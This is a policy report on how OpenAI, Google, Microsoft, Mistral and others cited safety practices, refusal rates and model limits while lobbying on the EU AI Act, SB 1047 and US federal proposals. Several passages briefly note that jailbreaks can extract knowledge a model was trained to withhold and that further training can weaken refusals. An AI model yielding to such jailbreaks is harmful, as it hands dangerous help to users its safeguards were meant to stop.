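# How AI developers used claims of safer models in lobbying on regulation

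## What safety claims did developers make, and which rules were at stake?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Between 2022 and 2026, they and their trade associations lobbied on the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 1047 and a series of proposals in the US Congress. They often told legislators that their models or their safety work were good, or better than before. Sometimes a company then asked for lighter duties. At other times it asked for stricter rules, or opposed a bill for reasons that had little to do with its models' safety.

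### How developers train models to refuse, and how they report it

A large language model, the kind of system behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, does not reward the model for declining requests. The developer therefore adds a later stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the answers they preferred more likely. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2023), wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that after pre-training, human feedback was the company's primary method for shaping GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time. He wrote that OpenAI also taught the model to try to refuse harmful requests.

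In March 2023, OpenAI staff demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to European Commission officials and told them that instructions could make the system refuse to explain, for example, how to create dangerous substances. Such refusals can fail. The model may still hold the knowledge it withholds, and a user who finds the right wording can sometimes extract it, a technique called jailbreaking. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported the meeting from the Commission's record and pointed out that researchers had used jailbreaks to get around such refusals.

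Developers measure a model's tendency to decline disallowed requests with a refusal rate, which is the share of requests it declines in a test set of requests that their policies disallow. The result depends heavily on the test set, because a model can decline nearly every plainly worded request and still answer many disguised ones.

Such figures usually appear in a system card, a report that the developer writes and publishes on a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) describes the company's cards as covering what its models can and cannot do, which risks it has tested for, and where it is still learning. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before release, but when Altman told senators how often the model refused, his footnote cited OpenAI's own system card.

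A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In a letter to a California legislator, Anthropic (2024) wrote that these policies call for testing each new generation of models for the capability to cause catastrophe, and for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold. The developer chooses the thresholds and, unless a law or contract provides otherwise, decides whether a model has reached them. In the same letter, Anthropic reported that when it first applied its own policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities, even though senior staff had spent months drafting the policy.

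### Three kinds of claim

"Our AI is safe" can mean several things, and developers often made more than one kind of claim in the same document.

A claim about model behaviour is a statement that a model acts more safely than an earlier one. Altman made one in his written testimony for a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, when he wrote that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Anyone with access to both models and the test requests could in principle repeat that comparison.

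Some safety claims concerned the developer's practices rather than the model's behavior. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper that called its approach to the risks of its general-purpose systems "industry-leading", referring to measures such as rules for business customers, reviews of new sign-ups and action against repeated abuse. OpenAI could take these steps because customers used its language model GPT-3 through the company's own service. If it had released GPT-3 for anyone to download, it would have lost most of this oversight, even though the model would have been the same.

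Developers and their associations also made claims about practice when they cited voluntary commitments, which are public promises on AI safety that no law enforces. Leading companies made such commitments to the White House in July 2023. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups urged legislators to vote against SB 1047 and noted that many of its members had signed those commitments.

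A claim about model limits is a statement that current models cannot cause the harm a rule is meant to prevent. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that current systems were "in most cases not yet capable" of catastrophic harm, such as large-scale cyberattacks and the production of bioweapons. But it added that the trend made such capabilities likely in the near future, and that developers needed regulatory incentives to invest in safety. NetChoice, a trade association, used a similar claim to oppose the bill. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) told California's governor that the harms the bill addressed were theoretical, since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, and contrasted them with what it called real damage to the state's economy.

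Only claims about model behaviour are claims that newer models are safer than older ones. A developer can have excellent monitoring even if its latest model is more dangerous than the last, and it can drop the monitoring without changing the model. Claims about limits rest on what models cannot yet do, so they tend to weaken as models become more capable. A legislator who accepted such a claim in 2024 would have good reason to ask for it again two years later.

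An accurate claim about a model's behaviour may not address the danger that a rule covers. A newer model may refuse more often and also give more useful help to someone who gets past its refusals. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill's March 2024 text, a model had a "hazardous capability" even if that capability would appear only after outside experts had modified the model or trained it further. Since further training can weaken refusals, a high refusal rate would not have shown that a model fell outside that definition.

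### The three fights

| Fight | Dates | What the rules required or would have required | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal 2021; final negotiations in the second half of 2023; in force August 2024 | Strict duties for high-risk uses of AI, and separate duties for makers of general-purpose models | Became law, without treating every general-purpose model as high-risk |
| California's SB 1047 | First Senate hearing on the text April 2024; veto September 2024 | Safety protocols, risk assessments and a shutdown capability for the most powerful models | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
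| Hearings and bills in the US Congress | Senate hearing May 2023; unresolved in December 2026 | No single rule: ideas ranged from licences for the most capable models to a ban on state AI laws | No comprehensive federal law |

The AI Act classifies AI mainly by use. Systems used for purposes such as selecting job applicants or deciding who may enter a school are high-risk and subject to strict duties before and after sale. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. This scheme did not fit general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The same model might draft a birthday card or rank job applicants. In 2022 and 2023, EU legislators debated whether to treat such models as high-risk by default, and OpenAI's white paper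 came early in that debate.

The final law gave developers of general-purpose models their own list of duties, most of which took effect in August 2025. OpenAI summarised them in its primer as technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by how much computation was used to train them, must also evaluate and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

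SB 1047 covered fewer companies and a narrower set of dangers. Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and later versions added a cost threshold of $100 million. The harms it named included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. According to a later summary by a California Assembly committee, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols before training, to assess risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, and to undergo outside audits. One of the main disputes was over pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for inadequate precautions even when no harm has occurred.

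In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on a system's actual risks. He did not base the veto on a claim that the models were safe enough.

Congress never had a single equivalent bill. In May 2023 Altman asked senators to consider licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold. Much of the later argument was about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the sequence of events. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December an executive order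 still directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers of models above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

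There was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December, when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Democrats had by then won both houses in the midterm elections. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expected them to press for safety rules on frontier models, but thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also found it unclear what shape the effort would take.

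### What the documents show and what they leave out

The evidence of what developers told legislators comes from letters, testimony, papers sent to officials, and minutes that governments released under freedom-of-information requests. Letters and testimony give a company's position in its own words, but the company could expect the public to read them. Papers written for officials can be more revealing. OpenAI's white paper became public only in June 2023, nine months after the company sent it, when TIME published it alongside Perrigo's article. Minutes are weaker evidence of exact wording because an official chose what to record and how to summarize it.

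Campaigners have made other papers public. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models "regulatory overreach". The group campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, so its interpretations warrant more caution than the documents it quotes.

Most private meetings left no public account of what anyone said. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had registered in 2023, up to mid-October. Companies and trade associations took part in 185 of them. The count is incomplete because it includes only meetings registered under a title or subject mentioning AI. Freedom-of-information requests can produce minutes of the Commission's meetings, but they don't cover meetings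 with individual members of the Parliament. The final negotiations between the EU institutions were also secret.

Participants' accounts occasionally add to the written record. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had assured her it was doing all it could to ensure safe AI and had also called for "flexibility". Her account does not establish whether OpenAI presented its safety efforts as a reason for flexibility. An argument's absence from the surviving papers does not prove that no lobbyist made it, and a trade association's letter does not show what each of its members believed.

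### When a safety claim counts as an argument for lighter rules

Companies routinely praise their own safety work when they write to legislators, and the praise may be unrelated to what they ask for. The test for each document is whether the company gave safety progress as a reason for lighter or later rules, for example by writing that its safeguards justify an exemption. Mentioning safety progress near such a request is not enough.

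At OpenAI's first meeting with the Commission, in June 2022, the company's staff were worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk, according to the official record. A Commission source who spoke to Perrigo anonymously recalled them saying that they knew the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them. The source said they did not explicitly use those efforts to ask for less stringent regulation. Three months later, in the white paper, OpenAI did cite its protective measures in asking for an exemption, but it based the argument on company practice, not on a comparison between newer and older models.

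In his 2023 testimony, by contrast, Altman gave figures for a safer model and requested licensing or registration in the same document. When OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener to oppose SB 1047, it did not claim that any of its models had become safer. It mentioned that the voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", but based its opposition on national security, competitiveness and the need for federal rules.

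## How did OpenAI argue that GPT-3 and DALL·E should not count as high-risk in the EU?

In 2022 the AI Act was still a draft. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, were revising it separately. Each produced wording that could have placed GPT-3 and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E under the duties for high-risk systems. OpenAI asked for changes to both texts in a September 2022 white paper.

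### The drafts of spring 2022

Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations until the end of 2021, had proposed that putting a general-purpose system on the market should not by itself trigger any duties under the Act. France chaired the negotiations for the next six months, and on 13 May 2022 its government replaced that rule with new articles, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). Any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose would have to meet a reduced set of the high-risk requirements. Nearly all language models would have met this condition, because they can draft almost anything, including an assessment of a job applicant.

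OpenAI commented on the version of 15 June, in which the Council of the EU (2022) kept the same scheme. Article 4c of that version exempted a provider from the duties if it had explicitly excluded high-risk uses in the system's instructions or other information supplied with it. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it would not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of statistically significant trends of misuse also had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

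Parliament's wording came from a draft report of 20 April 2022 by the two members leading its work on the Act. They wanted to extend Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. One new clause covered systems intended to generate complex text from limited human input, such as news articles, novels and scientific articles, if the text would "falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". Another covered audio and video that convincingly imitated real people. The two members explained that such systems could deceive people and should therefore meet both the Act's transparency rules and its requirements for high-risk systems.

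The French draft would have required general-purpose providers to manage risks, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. They would also have had to register their systems, monitor them after release and carry out a conformity assessment. Perrigo described this as a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials, but the French text prescribed an internal check for general-purpose systems. The provider would examine its own documentation and verify that its design process and monitoring matched it. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence French presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable*, a French version of the draft allowed fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of annual worldwide turnover.

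At OpenAI's first meeting with the Commission, in June 2022, its three employees wanted officials to clarify the risk framework and explain how the company could help. Perrigo's anonymous Commission source said officials came away thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation". The employees did not explicitly ask for lighter rules on the strength of their safety work, and the source said they "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI's white paper proposed specific amendments three months later.

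### An exemption for providers that look for misuse

OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. To show that it controlled such uses, the company described its extra scrutiny of applications in fields such as law, medicine, politics and finance. It would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide whether someone was eligible for a job, but it might support one who used the model to suggest wording for a job advertisement that a person then reviewed.

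OpenAI believed that Article 4c already exempted it from the high-risk duties, "given the protective measures we employ". This was the paper's plainest use of the company's safety practices as a reason for avoiding those duties. But OpenAI objected to a condition under which providers could lose the exemption if they had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. It argued that a provider could lose the exemption by investigating how people might abuse its system, while one that didn't investigate could keep it. OpenAI proposed deleting the condition and exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took reasonable measures against it.

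The French wording did have this flaw, as OpenAI's own publications show. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Some of them promoted dubious medical products, a use that OpenAI's early risk assessments had emphasized less than political influence campaigns. A regulator could have cited that post as proof that OpenAI had reason to expect misuse. The outcome would have depended on what "misused" meant, since the draft did not define it and spam is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III.

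But OpenAI's replacement would have removed the requirement of good faith along with the flaw, because both were in the same paragraph. The new wording would also have let a provider keep its exemption while much high-risk use continued, as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable". Another paragraph of Article 4c, which OpenAI did not ask to delete, would still have required providers to act on significant trends of misuse.

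The white paper gave no figures to show that OpenAI's measures worked. To support the description "industry-leading", it cited best practices that OpenAI had published with other AI labs, which set out what developers should do but do not compare how well they do it. OpenAI was more candid in its March post, which made two points that the white paper left out. OpenAI wrote there that many risks of language models "remain hard to measure and therefore hard to monitor". It also reported that limiting the length of the text GPT-3 could produce, which was meant to hinder disinformation, had made little difference to violations of its policies.

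### The clause on text that passes as human

In the white paper, OpenAI argued that Parliament's new Annex III clause could make GPT-3 and DALL·E "inherently high-risk systems" because they were theoretically capable of producing the content the clause described. It proposed dropping the clause and relying on Article 52, which already required providers and users of AI to disclose artificial content in certain cases.

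OpenAI quoted the clause without the words "complex" and "on the basis of limited human input", which made it look broader than it was. The clause also covered only systems *intended* to generate such text, not every system capable of it. OpenAI's argument was weak for DALL·E, because the companion clause on imitations of real people listed audio and video, and DALL·E made still images. Its case was better for GPT-3, because writing articles was an obvious use of the model, and under the French draft, general-purpose providers had to read "intended purpose" as any possible high-risk use. If the final law had combined the two texts, GPT-3 would probably have fallen under the clause.

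OpenAI listed several safeguards to support its request. Companies that built on its models had to avoid misleading users into thinking they were dealing with a human. OpenAI could verify whether DALL·E had made a given image, and it prohibited images of specific individuals. OpenAI wrote that, with these safeguards, it believed the output of GPT-3 and DALL·E "does not mislead people".

The safeguards did not fully support that conclusion. A person who asks GPT-3 for a news article knows that a machine wrote it, but Parliament's two lead members were worried about people who later read the article on a website and may not know. The paper described a tool for verifying the origin of images but nothing similar for text. OpenAI was already looking for ways to allow some images of specific individuals. That change might have been harmless, but it shows that the company could relax a voluntary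 safeguard after citing it to legislators.

OpenAI suggested that legislators could, if necessary, amend Article 52 to require providers to watermark artificial content or keep the ability to confirm that their system had produced it. The disagreement was over whether disclosure was enough or providers should also have to manage risks and document their systems before release.

### Safety updates without a new conformity assessment

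The draft Act required a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, meaning a change that affected its compliance with the Act or altered its intended purpose. OpenAI feared that this would delay safety fixes. It released models with tight restrictions, watched how people used them, and then frequently adjusted both the models and the restrictions, a practice it called iterative deployment. According to the white paper, this helped to ensure that its systems "are continuously becoming safer, less biased, and more useful".

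This is the closest the white paper comes to a claim about model behaviour, because it implies that later versions are safer than earlier ones. But it only describes a general process, and OpenAI named no two versions and reported no test that compared them. The white paper did not mention InstructGPT, a more specific example that OpenAI could have used. OpenAI had made this series of models by training GPT-3 further to follow users' intentions. In its March post, it wrote that developers overwhelmingly preferred these models to the originals, and linked the preference partly to fewer harmful or incorrect answers.

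OpenAI argued that safety depended on frequent changes to its systems and that the law should not require an assessment before each one. It did not argue that the systems had become safe enough to leave unregulated. The paper's example was hate speech, which takes new forms as new social movements arise, so a provider may need to update its system quickly. OpenAI therefore proposed that a change made for safety reasons should not count as a substantial modification if the provider could not reasonably expect it to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the provider later had reason to believe that such harm had occurred or was likely, it would have to roll the change back, and could reintroduce it only after a new conformity assessment.

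The French draft already exempted some changes to high-risk systems that continued to learn after release. If the provider had planned and documented the changes at the first assessment, they did not require another one. This exemption would not have covered a change made to address a form of hate speech that nobody had foreseen, so OpenAI had found a real gap. But the burden was smaller than the paper implied, because an update that did not affect compliance or purpose was not a substantial modification. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that, as it mainly provided general-purpose systems, the conformity assessment "may not be implicated at all". It was concerned about high-risk applications that it or its customers might build.

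The proposal also relied on the provider to judge in advance whether a change was harmless, but safety changes can do unexpected damage. OpenAI acknowledged in its March post that filtering harmful material out of training data "can introduce harmful biases". A filter against hate speech might, for instance, stop people from describing abuse they had received. The rollback would limit such damage only after someone had noticed it or had reason to predict it, and it would bring back the problem the update was meant to solve. OpenAI's wording did not require the provider to tell a regulator about the change. Requiring providers to record each safety update and report it afterwards would have preserved the speed OpenAI wanted while giving officials something to check.

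OpenAI raised the value of frequent adjustment again on 31 March 2023, when it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission. An employee told officials that "learning by operating" was "of great importance", which Perrigo explained as the company's term for releasing models and adjusting them in response to public use. The passages he quoted from the Commission's record contain no comparison with an earlier model and no request for lighter rules.

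### Job advertisements and exam questions

Annex III of the draft listed recruitment systems, "notably for advertising vacancies", and systems for assessing students as high-risk. OpenAI pointed out that a customer used GPT-3 to help people write and edit job descriptions, and that teachers could use it to draft test questions. The white paper's last request was to limit these two areas to uses that materially affect a person's opportunities in work or education.

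Here OpenAI relied more on the low risk of the tasks than on its own precautions. A person would review the job description or select the test questions, and the model would not make decisions about applicants or students. The company added that it generally disallowed most of the uses the Act deemed high-risk. These are reasonable grounds for not classifying a drafting aid as high-risk, and they do not depend on whether GPT-3 was a safe model.

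OpenAI's proposed wording was less careful than its explanation. The company agreed that a system should count as high-risk if employers relied on it as a "primary input" to hiring decisions, but its amendment covered systems intended to "make" decisions about a person's suitability. The amendment also mentioned screening and evaluation, but if a tool scored applicants and left the choice to a manager, its seller could still have argued that it made no decision. Parliament's lead members avoided this ambiguity in their own addition on health and life insurance, which covered systems that make decisions or assist in them.

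In the same part of the paper, OpenAI said it expected unforeseen high-risk uses to emerge. It supported a fast procedure for adding them to Annex III, which could have led to stricter rules. It also welcomed a proposal from the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, to let the Commission remove uses from the list.

### What Parliament adopted in June 2023

Parliament approved its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. It matched several of OpenAI's requests, though less closely on general-purpose systems than on the rest.

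Parliament created a separate category for "foundation models", models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, instead of treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Their providers' duties, quoted in a summary on LexBlog, would have included showing through testing and analysis that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category, though its white paper had instead asked for an exemption that depended on a provider's precautions. Parliament's negotiators moved away from that idea. The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft from April, stated that the requirements should apply however a model was distributed, so a developer could not have avoided them by keeping its model behind a monitored service. The duties in the final law came out of later negotiations.

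Parliament also left out the clause on text that passes as human. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for." OpenAI did want this result, but it is unclear how it came about. OpenAI sent the white paper to officials of the Commission and the Council, whereas the clause was in Parliament's own draft. The company may have made the same case to members of the Parliament, whose meetings often leave no public record.

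On employment and education, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said a later exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", because it exempted systems that only assist human decisions or have no material effect on them. Perrigo's article mentioned no matching change for OpenAI's proposal on safety updates.

These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because OpenAI was one of many companies pressing for the same outcome. Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose, not on those that build general-purpose systems. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by software and industry associations, also responded to the French proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* blamed lobbying by large technology companies as a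 whole for weakening the Act. OpenAI cannot have secured the exemption for excluded uses at that first meeting in June 2022, because it was already in the French text of 13 May. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, after it had sent the white paper, so the technology was much better known to legislators by the time of the vote. Perrigo reported neither an official's account of why a clause changed nor a draft that adopted OpenAI's distinctive wording, either of which would be stronger evidence.

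### Did OpenAI refuse to make its own practices binding?

Leufer read the white paper at Perrigo's request and summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate". He found it confusing that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety work, but refused when someone proposed making that work the legal minimum.

Leufer's objection is strongest on who would check OpenAI's practices. OpenAI described extensive monitoring and review, yet it wanted an exemption from the duties to document such work, assess it formally and register the system. If its practices were as good as it said, many of those duties should have been easy to meet. But Leufer overstated OpenAI's refusal. Its amendment to Article 4c would have written three of its practices into law as conditions for avoiding the high-risk duties, and a provider that failed to follow them would have faced the full set of duties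 for general-purpose systems. OpenAI did not, however, propose these practices as a minimum for every provider.

Chander criticized OpenAI's motives, saying that the company, like many large technology companies, had used AI's "utility and public benefit" to mask a financial interest in weaker rules. The paper does appeal to public benefit, mainly in the passages on schools and recruitment. But an amendment can be sensible even if the company proposing it has a financial interest in it, and the strength of the case for leaving drafting aids out of the high-risk category doesn't depend on who makes it.

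An OpenAI spokesperson replied that policymakers had asked for the company's views, and that it had given them an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft based on that experience. The spokesperson added that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of ensuring safe AI. The statement did not address Leufer's question of why the law should not require practices that OpenAI already followed.

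## What did developers say against the EU's rules for general-purpose models?

After Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, it negotiated the final text with the Council and the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The talks nearly collapsed in November over foundation models. Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that built them, while France, Germany and Italy wanted to rely on codes of conduct. The companies mostly argued about cost, feasibility and whether the law should cover models at all, and said little about how safely their models behaved.

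### Binding duties or codes of conduct

Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called the new duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and write extensive documentation. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used in training.

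In October Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed three tiers of duties. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum, an association, and the German developer Aleph Alpha and two smaller firms, summarises the plan. Every provider would have had to document its model and carry out internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. "Very capable" models, defined by the amount of computation used to train them, would also have needed red-teaming by outside testers. The third tier would have covered systems with very many users. The Future Society, a think tank cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, estimated that about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, would have had a "very capable" model.

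The talks broke down on 9 November. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), at a Council working group some member states objected to any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm said the main countries to change position were France, Germany and Italy, and attributed the change to pressure from their national AI companies.

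Later that month the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated an unofficial paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card describing what the model could do, its limits, and the results of tests for bias and security. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but legislators could add them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency commitments without correcting the breaches. The card was the only mandatory element, and the governments proposed no explicit duty to fix problems the tests found.

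The Commission had proposed a two-tier plan as a compromise, but France, Germany and Italy rejected it, TIME reported. A Parliament official called the three governments' paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

### Regulating uses instead of models

The three governments argued that the risks came from applications of AI, not from the technology. Developers had been making the same argument for months. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral, called his company's models "almost a programming language" at a conference, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He said the companies building applications on them should make those applications safe.

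Mensch described a model "as a tool — almost as a programming language", and he returned to the comparison in November. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), he wrote that nobody regulates the C programming language on the grounds that it can be used to write malware, and said of models that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". His point was that a model has no risk to regulate until someone puts it to use. He compared no models and cited no tests to support the claim about behaviour.

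Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Microsoft developed the argument in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a paper of 11 September, writing that a provider cannot foresee many of the ways customers will use its model. It asked legislators to replace "reasonably foreseeable risks" with "identified risks". That wording could have rewarded providers for not looking for risks, since a risk nobody had identified would create no duty. A year earlier, OpenAI had complained of the same flaw in the Council's draft.

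Technology trade associations joined the criticism late in the negotiations. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement of 27 November, criticised the proposals on foundation models for their "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions".

The argument works well for harms that depend on context. For example, whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends largely on how an employer sets it up and uses it. The argument works less well for dangerous knowledge or skills that a model acquires in training. A user can ask a model directly for help with a cyberattack, which a programming language doesn't offer. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also be unable to inspect or retrain it. Google conceded part of this in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023). It wanted the Act to cover general-purpose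 systems only in high-risk uses, but it also wrote that "the a priori presence of harmful capabilities" drives risk.

### Cost, competition and the compute threshold

European companies put more weight on competition. In an open letter, 150 of them warned of "disproportionate compliance costs". Cédric O, a former French digital minister and adviser to Mistral who helped initiate the letter, wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories warned that the Spanish plan would raise operating costs and delay companies' entry to the market. After negotiators reached a deal in December, Aleph Alpha (2023) still feared a competitive disadvantage and legal uncertainty for smaller providers. These concerns may have been justified, but they would apply whether or not a model was safe.

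Aleph Alpha nevertheless accepted more regulation in its joint statement than the German government did a month later. The signatories did not oppose tiers and acknowledged that very capable models can pose greater risks. They proposed that companies that kept their models closed should face regular red-teaming by outside testers before release and independent audits afterwards. Companies that published their models and risk documentation would have faced lighter duties. Vranken wrote in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both pressed their governments to resist the rules. If so, Aleph Alpha may have opposed the rules more strongly in private than in public, or the government may have gone further than the company asked.

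Google and Aleph Alpha objected to using the amount of computation to decide which models needed stricter rules. Google explained that more computation reliably produces a more capable model only if the design, training method and data stay the same. A developer can get better performance from less computation by improving the algorithm, or by training a small model on the behaviour of a larger one. Google therefore preferred to classify models by their performance in tests, and compared this to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting how the factory built it.

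Google was right that a small model can be dangerous and that a fixed threshold goes out of date. But it called the tests it preferred "still very nascent" and wanted voluntary codes to define them. A regulator can measure the computation used to train a model before anyone has agreed on how to test it, but Google's alternative would have left the stricter tier without a working definition until companies and officials agreed on one.

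### Company practice and model limits

Google also argued that tests were better than compute thresholds because they "take account of safety measures". It described two models trained with the same amount of computation, only one of which had undergone careful data checks and continuous safety testing. Google wrote that this model would be much safer, although both would fall on the same side of a compute threshold. This is close to arguing that developers should have lighter duties for models on which they have done safety work. But Google did not say that its own models were like the safer one, or that its newer models were safer than its older ones. The value of this approach would also have depended heavily on which tests were used, since a high refusal rate does not rule out dangerous capabilities.

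When Microsoft asked legislators to remove the references to independent experts, it wrote that it had committed to arrange access for independent auditors to its new and highly capable models. It argued that a requirement covering every foundation model would be disproportionate, that too few qualified auditors existed, and that it was unclear who would count as independent. It did not argue that its own commitment made the requirement unnecessary. Legislators could have met the objection about proportionality without removing the references, by requiring independent experts only for the most capable models, which Microsoft had already promised to open to auditors.

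Google made similar objections to compulsory outside red-teaming. It welcomed red-teaming in general, but said that there were no settled standards, that qualified testers were scarce and that outside testing could expose trade secrets or security flaws. It proposed that companies disclose their testing methods but not the results, which would have made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the testing had worked. Google added that providers "already prepare technical documentation", but they do not necessarily disclose it. Stanford researchers quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory found that providers "rarely disclose adequate information" on their data, computing power and deployment.

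Google also argued that companies should continue to assess their own compliance because foundation models "of any capability" posed no "concrete risk". Taken literally, this includes models that nobody had yet built. Google offered no evidence for this claim, and wrote elsewhere in the paper that new capabilities "could present new risks". It may have meant only that a risk becomes concrete once someone applies a model to a task, which would be another version of the argument for regulating uses.

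Less is known about Meta's and OpenAI's reasoning. Meta sent member states a 134-page table that set its own wording and justifications beside the three institutions' texts. Corporate Europe Observatory's account of the table focuses on copyright and environmental reporting. For the final negotiations, the account quotes no position paper from OpenAI. Altman had said publicly earlier in the year that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not, a threat he later withdrew.

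Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha did not compare newer models with older ones when they argued against the rules for foundation models. The 2023 dispute therefore offers little evidence that developers fought these rules by pointing to safer models.

### The duties that became law

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. They kept binding duties for general-purpose models. They also kept a compute threshold, despite objections from Google and Aleph Alpha.

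The law gives every provider duties on documentation, copyright and training content, and it kept a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk". According to OpenAI, this tier includes models trained with 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Providers of these models must notify the Commission that a model meets the criteria, evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, can ask any provider for its technical documentation.

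The three governments' idea of a code remained, but its role changed. Providers could use a code of practice to show that they complied with their duties, but those duties would bind them whether or not they signed the code.

### What companies wanted changed in the Code of Practice

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the Code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Much of what is known about the companies' demands comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl published in spring 2025, before the Code was final.

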